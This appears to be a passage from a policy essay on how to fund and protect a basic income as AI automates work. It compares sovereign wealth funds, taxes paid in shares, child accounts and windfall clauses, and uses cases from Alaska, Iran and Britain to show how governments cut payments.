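Finland's experiment shows how much power officials lose when a payment is unconditional. The employment service did not know who was receiving the basic income, and it issued sanction statements to 10% of recipients and 8% of the control group for failing to meet its requirements. The statements did not affect recipients' basic income, but people in the control group risked losing their benefits. A basic income is much safer from such sanctions than a means-tested benefit or a guaranteed job.

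An unconditional income would have a large constituency. Under the national scheme described earlier, a $12,000 payment funded by a flat tax, the poorest three fifths of households today would receive more than they paid in tax for it. If income became as concentrated as wealth is now, about nine tenths would. Pensioners, a far smaller group, have successfully defended their benefits.

But people who share a financial interest may not act on it. The political scientist David Broockman, who worked on the American study, reports that getting the money did not make people more supportive of cash transfers. In interviews, some recipients said that other people would misuse the money. Some evidence also suggested that recipients came to value work more, even as a condition for government help. Pensioners rarely have such doubts about one another, because they think they earned their pensions.

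The American trial is a weak test of how people would defend a basic income, though, because no election could have taken the nonprofit's money away from the recipients. People often care more about keeping a benefit than about getting one. In a democracy with fair elections, people on a basic income would therefore probably be more like pensioners than like the helpless dependants Holmes describes.

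The argument that recipients could defend a basic income by voting becomes less convincing if votes stop deciding who governs. Today's pensioners also have the support of workers, who expect to retire one day and can strike if a government threatens pensions. Under broad automation, people living on a basic income would have no such allies.

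## Is owning a share of AI companies better than receiving cash?

A basic income gives people part of what the economy produces each year, but someone else still owns the machines. A government could instead give people shares in the companies that own the machines. They would then receive a portion of the profits and might also get a say in how the companies behave.

Several arrangements could give the public a share of AI companies' returns. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns can pay for public spending or dividends. Universal basic capital gives each person income-producing assets, usually in an individual account. A government can collect a tax in company shares instead of money. A company can adopt a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of its profits if they become enormous.

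| Design | How it gets assets | Who votes the shares | What people receive | Can people sell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign wealth fund | The government invests its revenue | The fund's managers | Public services or dividends | No |
| Individual accounts | The government and families pay in | Usually an investment company | The balance of their account | Usually, after a certain age |
| Tax paid in shares | Companies issue shares to the government | A public body | Whatever the legislature approves | No |
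| Windfall clause | It gets none, only a promise of future profits | The company's existing owners | Whatever the recipient of the money pays out | No |

### A tax and a stake that pay the same

Suppose an AI company earns $10 billion a year and pays all of it out to its owners. A 20% tax on profit brings the government $2 billion. If the government instead owns 20% of the shares, without voting rights, it gets $2 billion in dividends. The other owners get $8 billion either way, leaving other taxes aside.

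The two differ once the company does something else with its money.

| What the company does | 20% profit tax | 20% non-voting stake |
|---|---|---|
| Earns $10 billion and reinvests it | $2 billion | No cash, but shares worth about $2 billion more |
| Loses $10 billion | Nothing, and up to $2 billion less tax in later years | No cash, and the shares probably fall |
| Earns $10 billion and reports it in a tax haven | Little or nothing | The same claim as before |

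A stake has an advantage over a profits tax while companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no profits. If investors value a loss-making company at $500 billion, a 20% stake is worth $100 billion, and the government could sell some of it.

A stake in a parent company also covers the profits of its foreign subsidiaries. A country with no AI companies could buy shares in American ones, if it could afford them, and receive part of their worldwide profits without negotiating a tax treaty.

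Whether the government pays for its stake matters more than any of this. If investors want a 5% return, a company that earns $10 billion a year is worth $200 billion, and a 20% stake costs $40 billion. A government that borrows the money at 4% pays $1.6 billion a year in interest, and the remaining $400 million of its $2 billion in dividends compensates it for the risk. Buying shares at a fair price doesn't redistribute anything, whereas getting them for free does, because it is in effect a tax on the owners.

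A shareholder without votes also depends on the people who run the company. They could pay themselves huge salaries or license the company's best model cheaply to another firm they own. Tax inspectors can challenge such deals, while a non-voting shareholder might have to go to court.

### Buying before anyone knows

Korinek and Lockwood give a good reason for a government to pay full price for AI shares. The shares would help insure it against losing revenue from taxes on wages. Nobody knows how much AI will change the economy, or when. If AI stalls, the shares will earn modest returns, but the government will still have its taxes on wages. If AI replaces most workers, those taxes will shrink just as the shares are likely to pay more.

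Suppose automation would cost the US government $1 trillion a year in wage taxes. A fund that pays out 5% of its value each year would need $20 trillion to replace that. If AI shares would rise tenfold as automation spread, the government could buy $2 trillion worth now, about 6% of GDP. If it waited until everyone could see what AI would do, the same shares would cost $20 trillion. If AI automated less work than expected and the shares halved, the government would lose $1 trillion but keep its wage taxes.

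Owning shares through a fund only works if the fund owns the companies that end up with the profits. The most profitable AI company of 2040 may not exist yet, or competition may pass most of the gains on to customers. A fund that holds shares in many industries is safer than one that holds only today's AI laboratories, though it would gain less if those laboratories turned out to be the most profitable.

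### Norway's fund

Norway has the best-known working model. Its parliament set up a fund in 1990 to save the state's oil revenue, and by 2025 it was worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. Money from the fund goes into the state budget and pays for the same things as taxes. Norwegians don't own individual shares of the fund or get dividends from it.

Under the spending rule, governments should on average withdraw no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which they currently estimate at 3% a year. That is about $60 billion a year, or nearly $11,000 per person. They can withdraw more in a recession and less in a boom, so they don't have to adjust public services every time share prices rise or fall.

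Norway's finance ministry decides what the country's sovereign wealth fund may buy, subject to parliament. A separate arm of the central bank makes the investments, votes the shares and publishes its votes. The fund invests only abroad and can't hold more than 10% of the voting shares in a listed company. The government therefore has little reason to favour the companies it partly owns when it writes laws.

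The United States could copy the spending rule but not this separation, because most of the leading AI companies are American. It would also struggle to build a fund as large per person as Norway's, which would take about $120 trillion, almost four times US GDP.

Another difference, as Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute points out, is that Norway and Alaska filled their funds with revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). This is a fair objection to taking shares from private owners, but not to buying them with tax revenue.

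Norway's model may work best for rich countries without large AI companies. They can buy foreign shares, and they need a source of income that doesn't depend on taxing companies based elsewhere.

### Senator Sanders's tax in shares

The most ambitious American proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. It would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing hardware, large AI models or advanced robots. Each would have to issue enough new shares to give the government 50% of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and every existing owner's percentage would halve.

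The new shares would match the company's existing classes of stock, so the government would get votes as well as dividends. A founder who controls 60% of the votes through special shares would be left with 30%. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business.

Sanders's bill would make companies give the fund matching shares whenever they issued more, even after the initial transfer that his office calls a one-time tax in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half of it in the fund, and new investors put in $10 billion. The company is now worth $110 billion, so the fund's half has grown by $5 billion to $55 billion, although the fund has put in nothing. The earlier private owners lose that $5 billion. This is a 50% tax on raising money by selling shares, and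 companies would probably borrow more to avoid it.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend public stakes partly because such stakes can capture returns without discouraging investment. Sanders's version would lose much of that advantage. Even the initial tax would be unexpected only for today's companies. The founders of a start-up with $150 million in AI revenue would know they had to give up half the company if it grew much larger.

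Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 per person. But Congress would have to approve the money and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead.

The cash might also be hard to raise. The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, so most of the money would have to come from dividends. Companies pay the same dividend on every share of the same class, so to send the fund $350 billion, they would have to pay out about $700 billion in total. Some of them are losing money.

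Falling share prices are another risk. Technology shares can lose a quarter of their value or more within a year, as they did in 2022. If the fund fell by a quarter and stayed there, the payment would drop from $1,030 to about $770. The bill would average the fund's value over only one year, which would do little to protect the payment in a long slump. Sanders's office says the companies would bear such losses, not the federal government. The government would have spent nothing on the shares, but people who relied on the payment would still lose about $260.

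Opponents would probably challenge the tax in court as a seizure of property. An LPE Project article supporting such taxes cites a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The case suggests that a government needn't collect taxes in cash, but it doesn't settle whether a government can take half of a company.

The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee with Sanders as its only sponsor, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Like the other AI tax bills, it lapses in early January 2027.

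President Trump has also proposed a public stake in AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the White House had not said how large the stake should be. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into accounts for children. According to Semafor, officials dropped an earlier plan for a national fund in 2025 because of concerns about the national debt.

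### What AI companies have offered

OpenAI has proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that OpenAI did not specify where the fund would get its money. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

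According to Gardels, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that companies above a certain size hand over 2.5% of their market value in shares each year. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 27. In July 2026 Altman was floating a smaller idea, in which leading AI companies would give the public 5% of their shares, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Even if this covered every company in Sanders's estimate, paying out 5% of the value of those shares each year would give each person only about $100 annually.

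Anthropic's proposals depend on how bad unemployment gets. If it is around 5%, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends opening existing investment accounts to more people and letting them hold stakes in AI companies. It reserves sovereign wealth funds and other ways of sharing equity for unprecedented unemployment. By then AI shares would probably be very expensive, so a government that followed this advice would lose most of the insurance that Korinek and Lockwood describe. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists universal capital accounts in his own essay, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, alongside a basic income that governments could fund by taxing relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wants the government to send people cheques, which would give them no ownership.

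Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the public to own a stake in them as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. Giving away 5% of a company could be a good deal for the owners of the other 95% if it made the government reluctant to regulate the company.

### An account for every child

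The United States already has a small version of universal basic capital. A law passed in July 2025 created "Trump accounts", and the government pays $1,000 into one for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. Families, employers and others can together add up to $5,000 a year. The money goes into funds that track the US stock market, and children generally can't withdraw any until the year they turn 18.

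If shares earn 5% a year after inflation, the government's $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years. A child whose family also pays in $5,000 every year ends up with about $143,000. The accounts would give almost every child some capital, but they could widen the gap between rich and poor children unless the government paid in much more.

The amounts would have to be far larger to replace wages. At a payout of 5% a year, a person would need $240,000 to receive the $12,000 a year that OpenResearch's participants got. Giving that much to all 340 million Americans would cost about $82 trillion, more than two and a half times GDP. Universal basic capital can supplement people's pay today, but it could support them only if shares became much more valuable or the government spent decades building up the accounts.

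Index funds also miss companies that haven't sold shares to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic each became worth hundreds of billions of dollars while small investors couldn't buy their shares. Some ordinary workers benefit indirectly, since Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that several of the biggest public pension plans stand to gain from Anthropic's growth. A government could include everyone by collecting shares from private companies and dividing them among the accounts, which would combine Sanders's tax with Bessent's idea.

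People who are given shares in AI companies might sell them. In the early 1990s, Russia's government gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers for cash, and a small number of owners ended up with much of Russian industry. Selling wasn't necessarily foolish, because people who can't pay the rent need money immediately and can't wait as the rich can.

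Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* reports that Anthropic would let people withdraw money while they change careers. That would help people who lose their jobs early in the transition, but they could have nothing left by the end of it. A ban on selling shares would prevent this if it also stopped people from borrowing against them. But shares that can never be sold are very close to a basic income that varies with profits.

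### A promise to share a windfall

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed the windfall clause in 2020. Under it, an AI company would sign a binding agreement to donate part of its profits above some extreme level. They suggested defining that level as a share of world output.

For example, a company could promise 20% of any profit above 1% of world output. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so the company would owe nothing until its annual profit exceeded $1.2 trillion. If it made a profit of $2 trillion, it would owe $160 billion, or about $20 for each person in the world. Signing costs a company little today because it will probably never have to pay. That makes the promise easier to get than a tax, and it could benefit people in countries that can't tax the company. But it would do nothing for people who lost their jobs to AI in a competitive industry where no single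 company made that much profit.

In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that was to go to the nonprofit that controlled it. When it reorganised in October 2025, it removed the caps and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the shares instead. The nonprofit now gains even if OpenAI is only moderately successful, but it would get far less of the extreme profits the caps were meant for.

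### Who controls the shares?

Many supporters of public ownership want influence as well as income. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of government stakes. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, also want the public to co-own AI and consider a tax the best way to achieve this.

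DeHaven objects that a government can't regulate companies neutrally if it owns part of them. Suppose a safety agency wants to delay a new model, and the delay would lower AI share prices by 10%. The annual payment Sanders proposes would fall from $1,030 to about $930, and a government facing an election might prefer to allow the release. But a government that relied on taxing AI profits would face much the same temptation. Only a small stake or a small tax would avoid it, and neither would replace much lost income.

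Sanders would put control before profit. A seven-person commission would vote the public's shares and place directors on the companies' boards. The directors would pursue goals such as worker welfare and public safety, and nobody could sue them for doing so at the other shareholders' expense. This could make a dangerous company more cautious, but it could also reduce the value of the shares and the payments that depend on them.

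A fund that owns half of every AI company has little financial reason to want them to undercut each other. If one company cuts its prices and takes $1 billion of profit from another, the fund gains $500 million on one stake and loses $500 million on the other. The bill would bar the commission from using its votes to coordinate rivals, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when every public director has the same goals.

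Individual accounts would spread wealth more widely than voting power. Index fund managers normally vote the shares in their funds, and the three largest already cast roughly a quarter of the votes at big American companies. Putting trillions of dollars more into such funds would increase the managers' power. They could let account holders choose how to vote, but most people with a few thousand dollars in shares wouldn't study hundreds of resolutions.

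A public fund could instead let citizens elect the people who vote its shares, giving each person one vote that they couldn't sell. Under Sanders's bill, however, the president would appoint the commissioners from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House, with no more than four from any one party. A party that controlled the White House and Congress could therefore appoint four commissioners, a majority, who could decide how to vote the public's half of every large AI company in the country.

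## What would stop a later government from withdrawing the payments?

A government that needs its workers might agree to pay everyone a basic income. If machines then took over the work, that government or its successor could save a lot of money by cancelling the payments, and people could no longer strike to prevent it. Nineteenth-century elites faced a similar commitment problem and solved it by extending the vote. But those elites expected angry crowds to return in the next recession, whereas people whose work has lost its value may never regain their leverage.

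### Why both sides could gain from a deal and still not make one

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements will avoid waste, whoever starts in the stronger position. On the automated island, where repression cost 300 coins a year, both sides would be better off if owners instead paid workers 150 coins and workers gave up revolt. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), Daron Acemoglu argued that politics doesn't work this way because no higher authority can make the government keep such a deal once the threat of revolt has passed. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Political Coase Theorem*, players generally reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves to an agreement.

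Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* explains why the speed of the change also matters. Suppose the island's output is worth 10,000 coins, with 1,000 from this year and 9,000, at today's value, from all later years. By rebelling now, workers could secure 6,000, but the fighting would destroy 1,000 and leave owners with 3,000. Both sides would prefer a peaceful split that gave workers 6,500 and owners 3,500. But suppose automation will let owners take 8,000 of the later 9,000 by force. If workers wait, they can count on at most 2,000, which is all of this year's output plus the 1,000 that owners couldn't take later, so they do better by fighting now for 6,000.

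If automation raised the amount owners could secure to only 3,500 by next year, workers could count on as much as 6,500 and would have no reason to fight. Owners could compensate workers each year for the leverage they had lost. Workers could accept a fair deal every year and still end up with no leverage, unless they had put the money into something nobody could take from them.

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that England's rulers learned to keep their promises. Early Stuart kings forced people to lend them money and repaid it late. After the revolution of 1688, lenders trusted the government so much more that its debt grew from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% by the 1730s. North and Weingast argue that the new constitution lasted because it was self-enforcing,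 meaning that each side had reasons to respect it. The king needed taxes that only Parliament could grant, and he knew that two earlier kings had lost their thrones.

Automation could weaken both reasons. North and Weingast note that medieval rulers mostly repaid their debts, but that several major defaults came after a ruler found a more plentiful source of money. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants could lend on a larger scale. AI companies could be such a source for a modern government.

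Parliament also represented people with wealth, so the settlement protected the people whose money the king needed. After automation, the people whose money the government needs would be the owners of the machines. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that giving more institutions a veto makes promises more credible only under some partisan conditions. A second chamber that can block cuts won't help people on a basic income if the owners' allies control it.

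### Alaska's protected fund and unprotected dividend

Alaska's constitution protects the state's oil savings but not the dividends paid from them. In 1976, shortly before large oil revenues began to arrive, voters amended it to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties and similar revenue into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state can't spend the fund's principal without another amendment, but the legislature decides what to do with the income. In 1980 it approved a dividend for residents that rose with their years of residence. The US Supreme Court struck down this version, and the first payments, of $1,000 each, went out in 1982.

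An ordinary statute sets the payment formula. The formula takes 21% of the fund's net income over five years, which is slightly more than one average year's income, and divides half of that 21% among eligible residents.

In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, the legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it. An override required 45 of the 60 legislators, and they never held a vote. One serving and two former legislators sued. The 1976 amendment sends the fund's income to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law", and they argued that the dividend statute was such a law, so the money should reach residents automatically.

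The challengers lost in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Alaska's constitution generally forbids the state to reserve revenue for a particular purpose, so that legislators and governors keep control of spending. The Alaska Supreme Court held that the amendment made no exception for spending the fund's income. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it. A critic quoted in the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* complained that both could now ignore the statute.

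| Year | Payment per person | How the state set it |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | First dividend |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Veto |
| 2020 | $992 | Legislature |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Legislature, after oil prices rose; includes $662 of energy relief |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Legislature; includes $200 of energy relief |

Nearly 600,000 Alaskans qualified for the latest payment, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The payment buys about a third as much as the first one did.

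Voters have tried to get the full dividend back. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to pay it and to make up for earlier cuts, but no dividend since 2015 has matched the formula. Persily (2026) complains in *PFD promises are a political pest that spoils summer* that such promises return every election year. Walker ran again in 2026 and proposed ending the dividend in exchange for a single payment of $10,000, according to Stone (2026), in *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*. That is only ten years of dividends at the current $1,000, and future residents would get nothing. He wasn't among the four candidates in November, when the Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins won with 50.8% of the vote (Bickerton (2026), in *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff*).

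Full dividends are hard to restore because Alaska has no income tax or statewide sales tax. The fund's $3.8 billion transfer makes up about two thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue (Alaska News, *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state*, 2026), so every extra dollar of dividend means less for schools and roads, or a new tax. The recipients kept their votes but also wanted public services and low taxes, so Alaska is only weak evidence that elites will cancel payments to people without leverage. It does strongly suggest that a statute alone doesn't protect a payment, even in a democracy where nearly everyone receives it.

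### Iran's payments and American pensions

In December 2010, Iran's government raised the prices of fuel and bread, which it had subsidised heavily, and began paying almost everyone 455,000 rials (about $45) a month in compensation. The payments came to more than a quarter of a typical household's income. In 2014 a new government asked people who didn't need the money to give it up, but more than 70 million signed up to keep it.

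Inflation reduced the real cost of the payments after the appeal had failed to. The payment stayed at 455,000 rials while prices roughly quadrupled in eight years, so it lost about three quarters of its value without anyone having to vote for a cut. In 2022, the government ended a subsidy for imported food and gave most households new, larger payments, so it could evidently find the money when it needed people to accept the loss of the subsidy.

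American pensions have done much better with equally weak legal protection. The Supreme Court held in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that workers have no contractual right to Social Security, so Congress can cut it with an ordinary law. In 1981, President Reagan proposed large cuts for people who retired early, and the Senate rejected the idea by 96 votes to 0. Two years later Congress raised the retirement age from 65 to 67, but the change didn't begin to affect anyone until 2000. Unlike Alaska's dividend, Social Security is many recipients' main income, and its payments have risen automatically with prices since 1975. People in an automated economy would depend on a basic income much as recipients now depend on Social Security.

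### Ways to protect a payment

| Protection | Who could override it | What it would cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional right to the payment | A majority large enough to amend the constitution, or a government that controls the courts | Time and an open political fight |
| Individual ownership of shares | A legislature that taxes or seizes the shares | Lawsuits, compensation and nervous investors |
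| Indexation | A legislature that changes the index, or officials who falsify it | Little at first, because few people would notice |
| Independent fund | The legislature that wrote its rules | A public vote and the fund's future returns |
| Several separate funds | A single legislature, if it governs them all | Hardly more than closing one fund |
| Supermajority rule for cuts | A large enough bloc of legislators | Concessions to the last few members they need |

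A constitutional right to the payments can protect them if the government obeys its courts. In 2009 Latvia cut pensions by 10%, and by 70% for pensioners who still had jobs. Its Constitutional Court struck down the cuts within months, and the government had to repay the money. But when Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive tax on severance pay in 2010, the governing party used its two-thirds majority to take away much of the court's power over budget laws.

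A later government could take away people's shares as well as their payments, though shares seem safer because a government can cancel a payment in one budget but usually has to fight in court to seize property. Argentina nationalised about $30 billion of private pension savings in 2008. In 2010, Hungary told savers to move their private pension accounts to the state or lose part of their state pension, and about 97% moved them. Both governments could do this without touching rich investors' shares, because workers' savings were in a separate scheme. People's shares would be safer if they were legally identical to those of the rich, because a government couldn't easily seize them without threatening rich investors' shares too.

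Indexing Iran's payments would have prevented most of their erosion, but the choice of index matters. In 1980 Britain began linking its basic state pension to prices instead of earnings. Over about three decades, the pension fell from roughly a quarter of average earnings to a sixth, although pensioners could buy as much with it as before. A government can also falsify an index. From 2007 Argentina's official figures put inflation far below private estimates, which reduced what the state owed on bonds linked to prices. A fund needs protection from inflation too. Alaska's fund earned $8.2 billion in the latest financial year, but for the second year running the state moved no earnings into the protected principal to offset inflation, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026).

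Even if independent managers keep politicians from choosing a fund's investments, a legislature can still change the fund's purpose. Ireland set up a reserve fund in 2001 to pay for future pensions. After the financial crisis, the government changed the law and directed about €20 billion of it into two failing banks. Splitting the money among several funds would help only if different governments controlled them. A government would find it harder to seize a fund held abroad, but foreign governments could freeze it, as they froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022.

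A supermajority rule protects the outcome that takes effect when legislators can't agree. In Alaska, overriding the veto that cut the dividend required three quarters of legislators, so 16 were enough to keep the cut in place. A rule that continued last year's payment unless three quarters voted to reduce it would have protected the dividend.

Strict rules for amending a constitution slow changes down, but they don't prevent a determined majority from spending more now. Minnesota counts blank ballots as votes against an amendment, so one fails if 48% vote yes, 40% vote no and 12% leave the question blank (Kritzer, 2026, *Election 2026*). Yet in November 2026 voters approved an amendment that will raise payouts from a 168-year-old school fund by about 40% (Canizares, 2026, *Minnesota Voters Approve Permanent School Fund Amendment*).

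Kreiss-Tomkins wants to change the Alaska constitution's rules for the Permanent Fund and has said he would consider guaranteeing a dividend as part of a wider compromise. Without that guarantee, an amendment could easily protect the state's budget but not the dividend. Keithley (2026), in *The fiscal amendment*, warns against merely merging the fund's protected principal with the account that holds its spendable earnings. The state could then keep drawing money for its budget in bad years, while residents would still have no right to a share. Keithley, who campaigns for the dividend, would reserve half of each year's withdrawal for residents, or about $3,200 each from a withdrawal of $3.8 billion.

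All these protections rely on officials and soldiers obeying the law. A more radical design would fit the machines with security chips that shut them down if, say, more than a quarter of citizens withdrew permission. People would then have something to withhold again, as they did when the economy needed their labor. But a manufacturer could leave out the chips, and a large minority could shut down hospitals that everyone needed.

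### Distribute, then tax

The economists Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian proposed in *Addressing the Natural Resource Curse* (2003) that Nigeria pay its oil revenue directly to its citizens, because the government had wasted so much of it. Todd Moss developed the idea in *Oil to Cash* (2011), proposing that the state pay out the money and then tax some of it back. If a government pays each person $10,000 and collects $3,000 in tax, its budget is the same as if it had paid $7,000. But people can see that public services cost them $3,000, and a government that wants another $500 has to raise a tax openly.

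Alaska shows what people lose when the state skips this step. The 2016 veto cost each resident about $1,000, so a family of four lost $4,000. That was 8% of income for a family earning $50,000 and 0.8% for one earning $500,000. Keithley argues that withheld dividends spare high earners, non-residents and oil companies from paying for the government through taxes. If the state paid the full dividend and taxed incomes, it could take more from the richer family. Kreiss-Tomkins has called some broad-based tax or other revenue "basically inevitable", according to Keithley (2026), in *Does “Pro-Math” mean “Pro-Wealthy”?*

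Paler's pretend tax in Indonesia worked almost exactly like this and made people slightly more watchful. Distributing money and then taxing it would therefore probably preserve some scrutiny of the government, especially if people also received an itemised account of public spending. The effect might disappear if the government deducted the tax before sending the money, because people would see only the remaining $7,000.

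Taxing a basic income wouldn't restore fiscal leverage. If someone living on that income refused to pay $3,000 in tax, the government could subtract it from the next payment.

### Legislate early or wait?

The case for acting early is that people still have the leverage to get what they want. Powell describes research by Rui de Figueiredo, which found that a political party that expects to lose power for a long time may lock in a policy even if it is rigid and wasteful. Workers who expect to lose their leverage have the same reason to lock in payments. In the repression model of Acemoglu and colleagues, redistribution may be only a first stage, so generous early payments are not evidence that later ones will be safe.

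The case for waiting is that nobody knows how far the labour share will fall. A basic income of $12,000 would cost 13% of US GDP now, and heavy taxes on capital could still reduce wages. Rules written too early can also become outdated. Alaska's constitutional limit on state spending still starts from a $2.5 billion base, adjusted for population and inflation since 1981. Keithley complains that the limit isn't adjusted for private economic growth.

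A government could link the payment to the labour share instead of choosing an amount now. With US GDP at about $91,000 per person, each percentage point of GDP that moved from workers to owners would be worth about $910 a person. If a law paid out half of that, a ten-point fall in the labour share would add about $4,550 a year to each person's payment. But if nobody received anything until the labour share fell, Congress could repeal the law before then and few people would notice. Starting with $500 a year for everyone would cost about 0.5% of GDP and give every household a reason to defend the formula.

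A later legislature can repeal an old statute as easily as a new one, so passing a law early does not by itself protect the payments. People should first secure the things that are hardest to take back, such as widely held shares, independent courts and a rule that payments continue unless a large majority votes to cut them. Governments can adjust the size of the payments later, as AI's effects become clearer.
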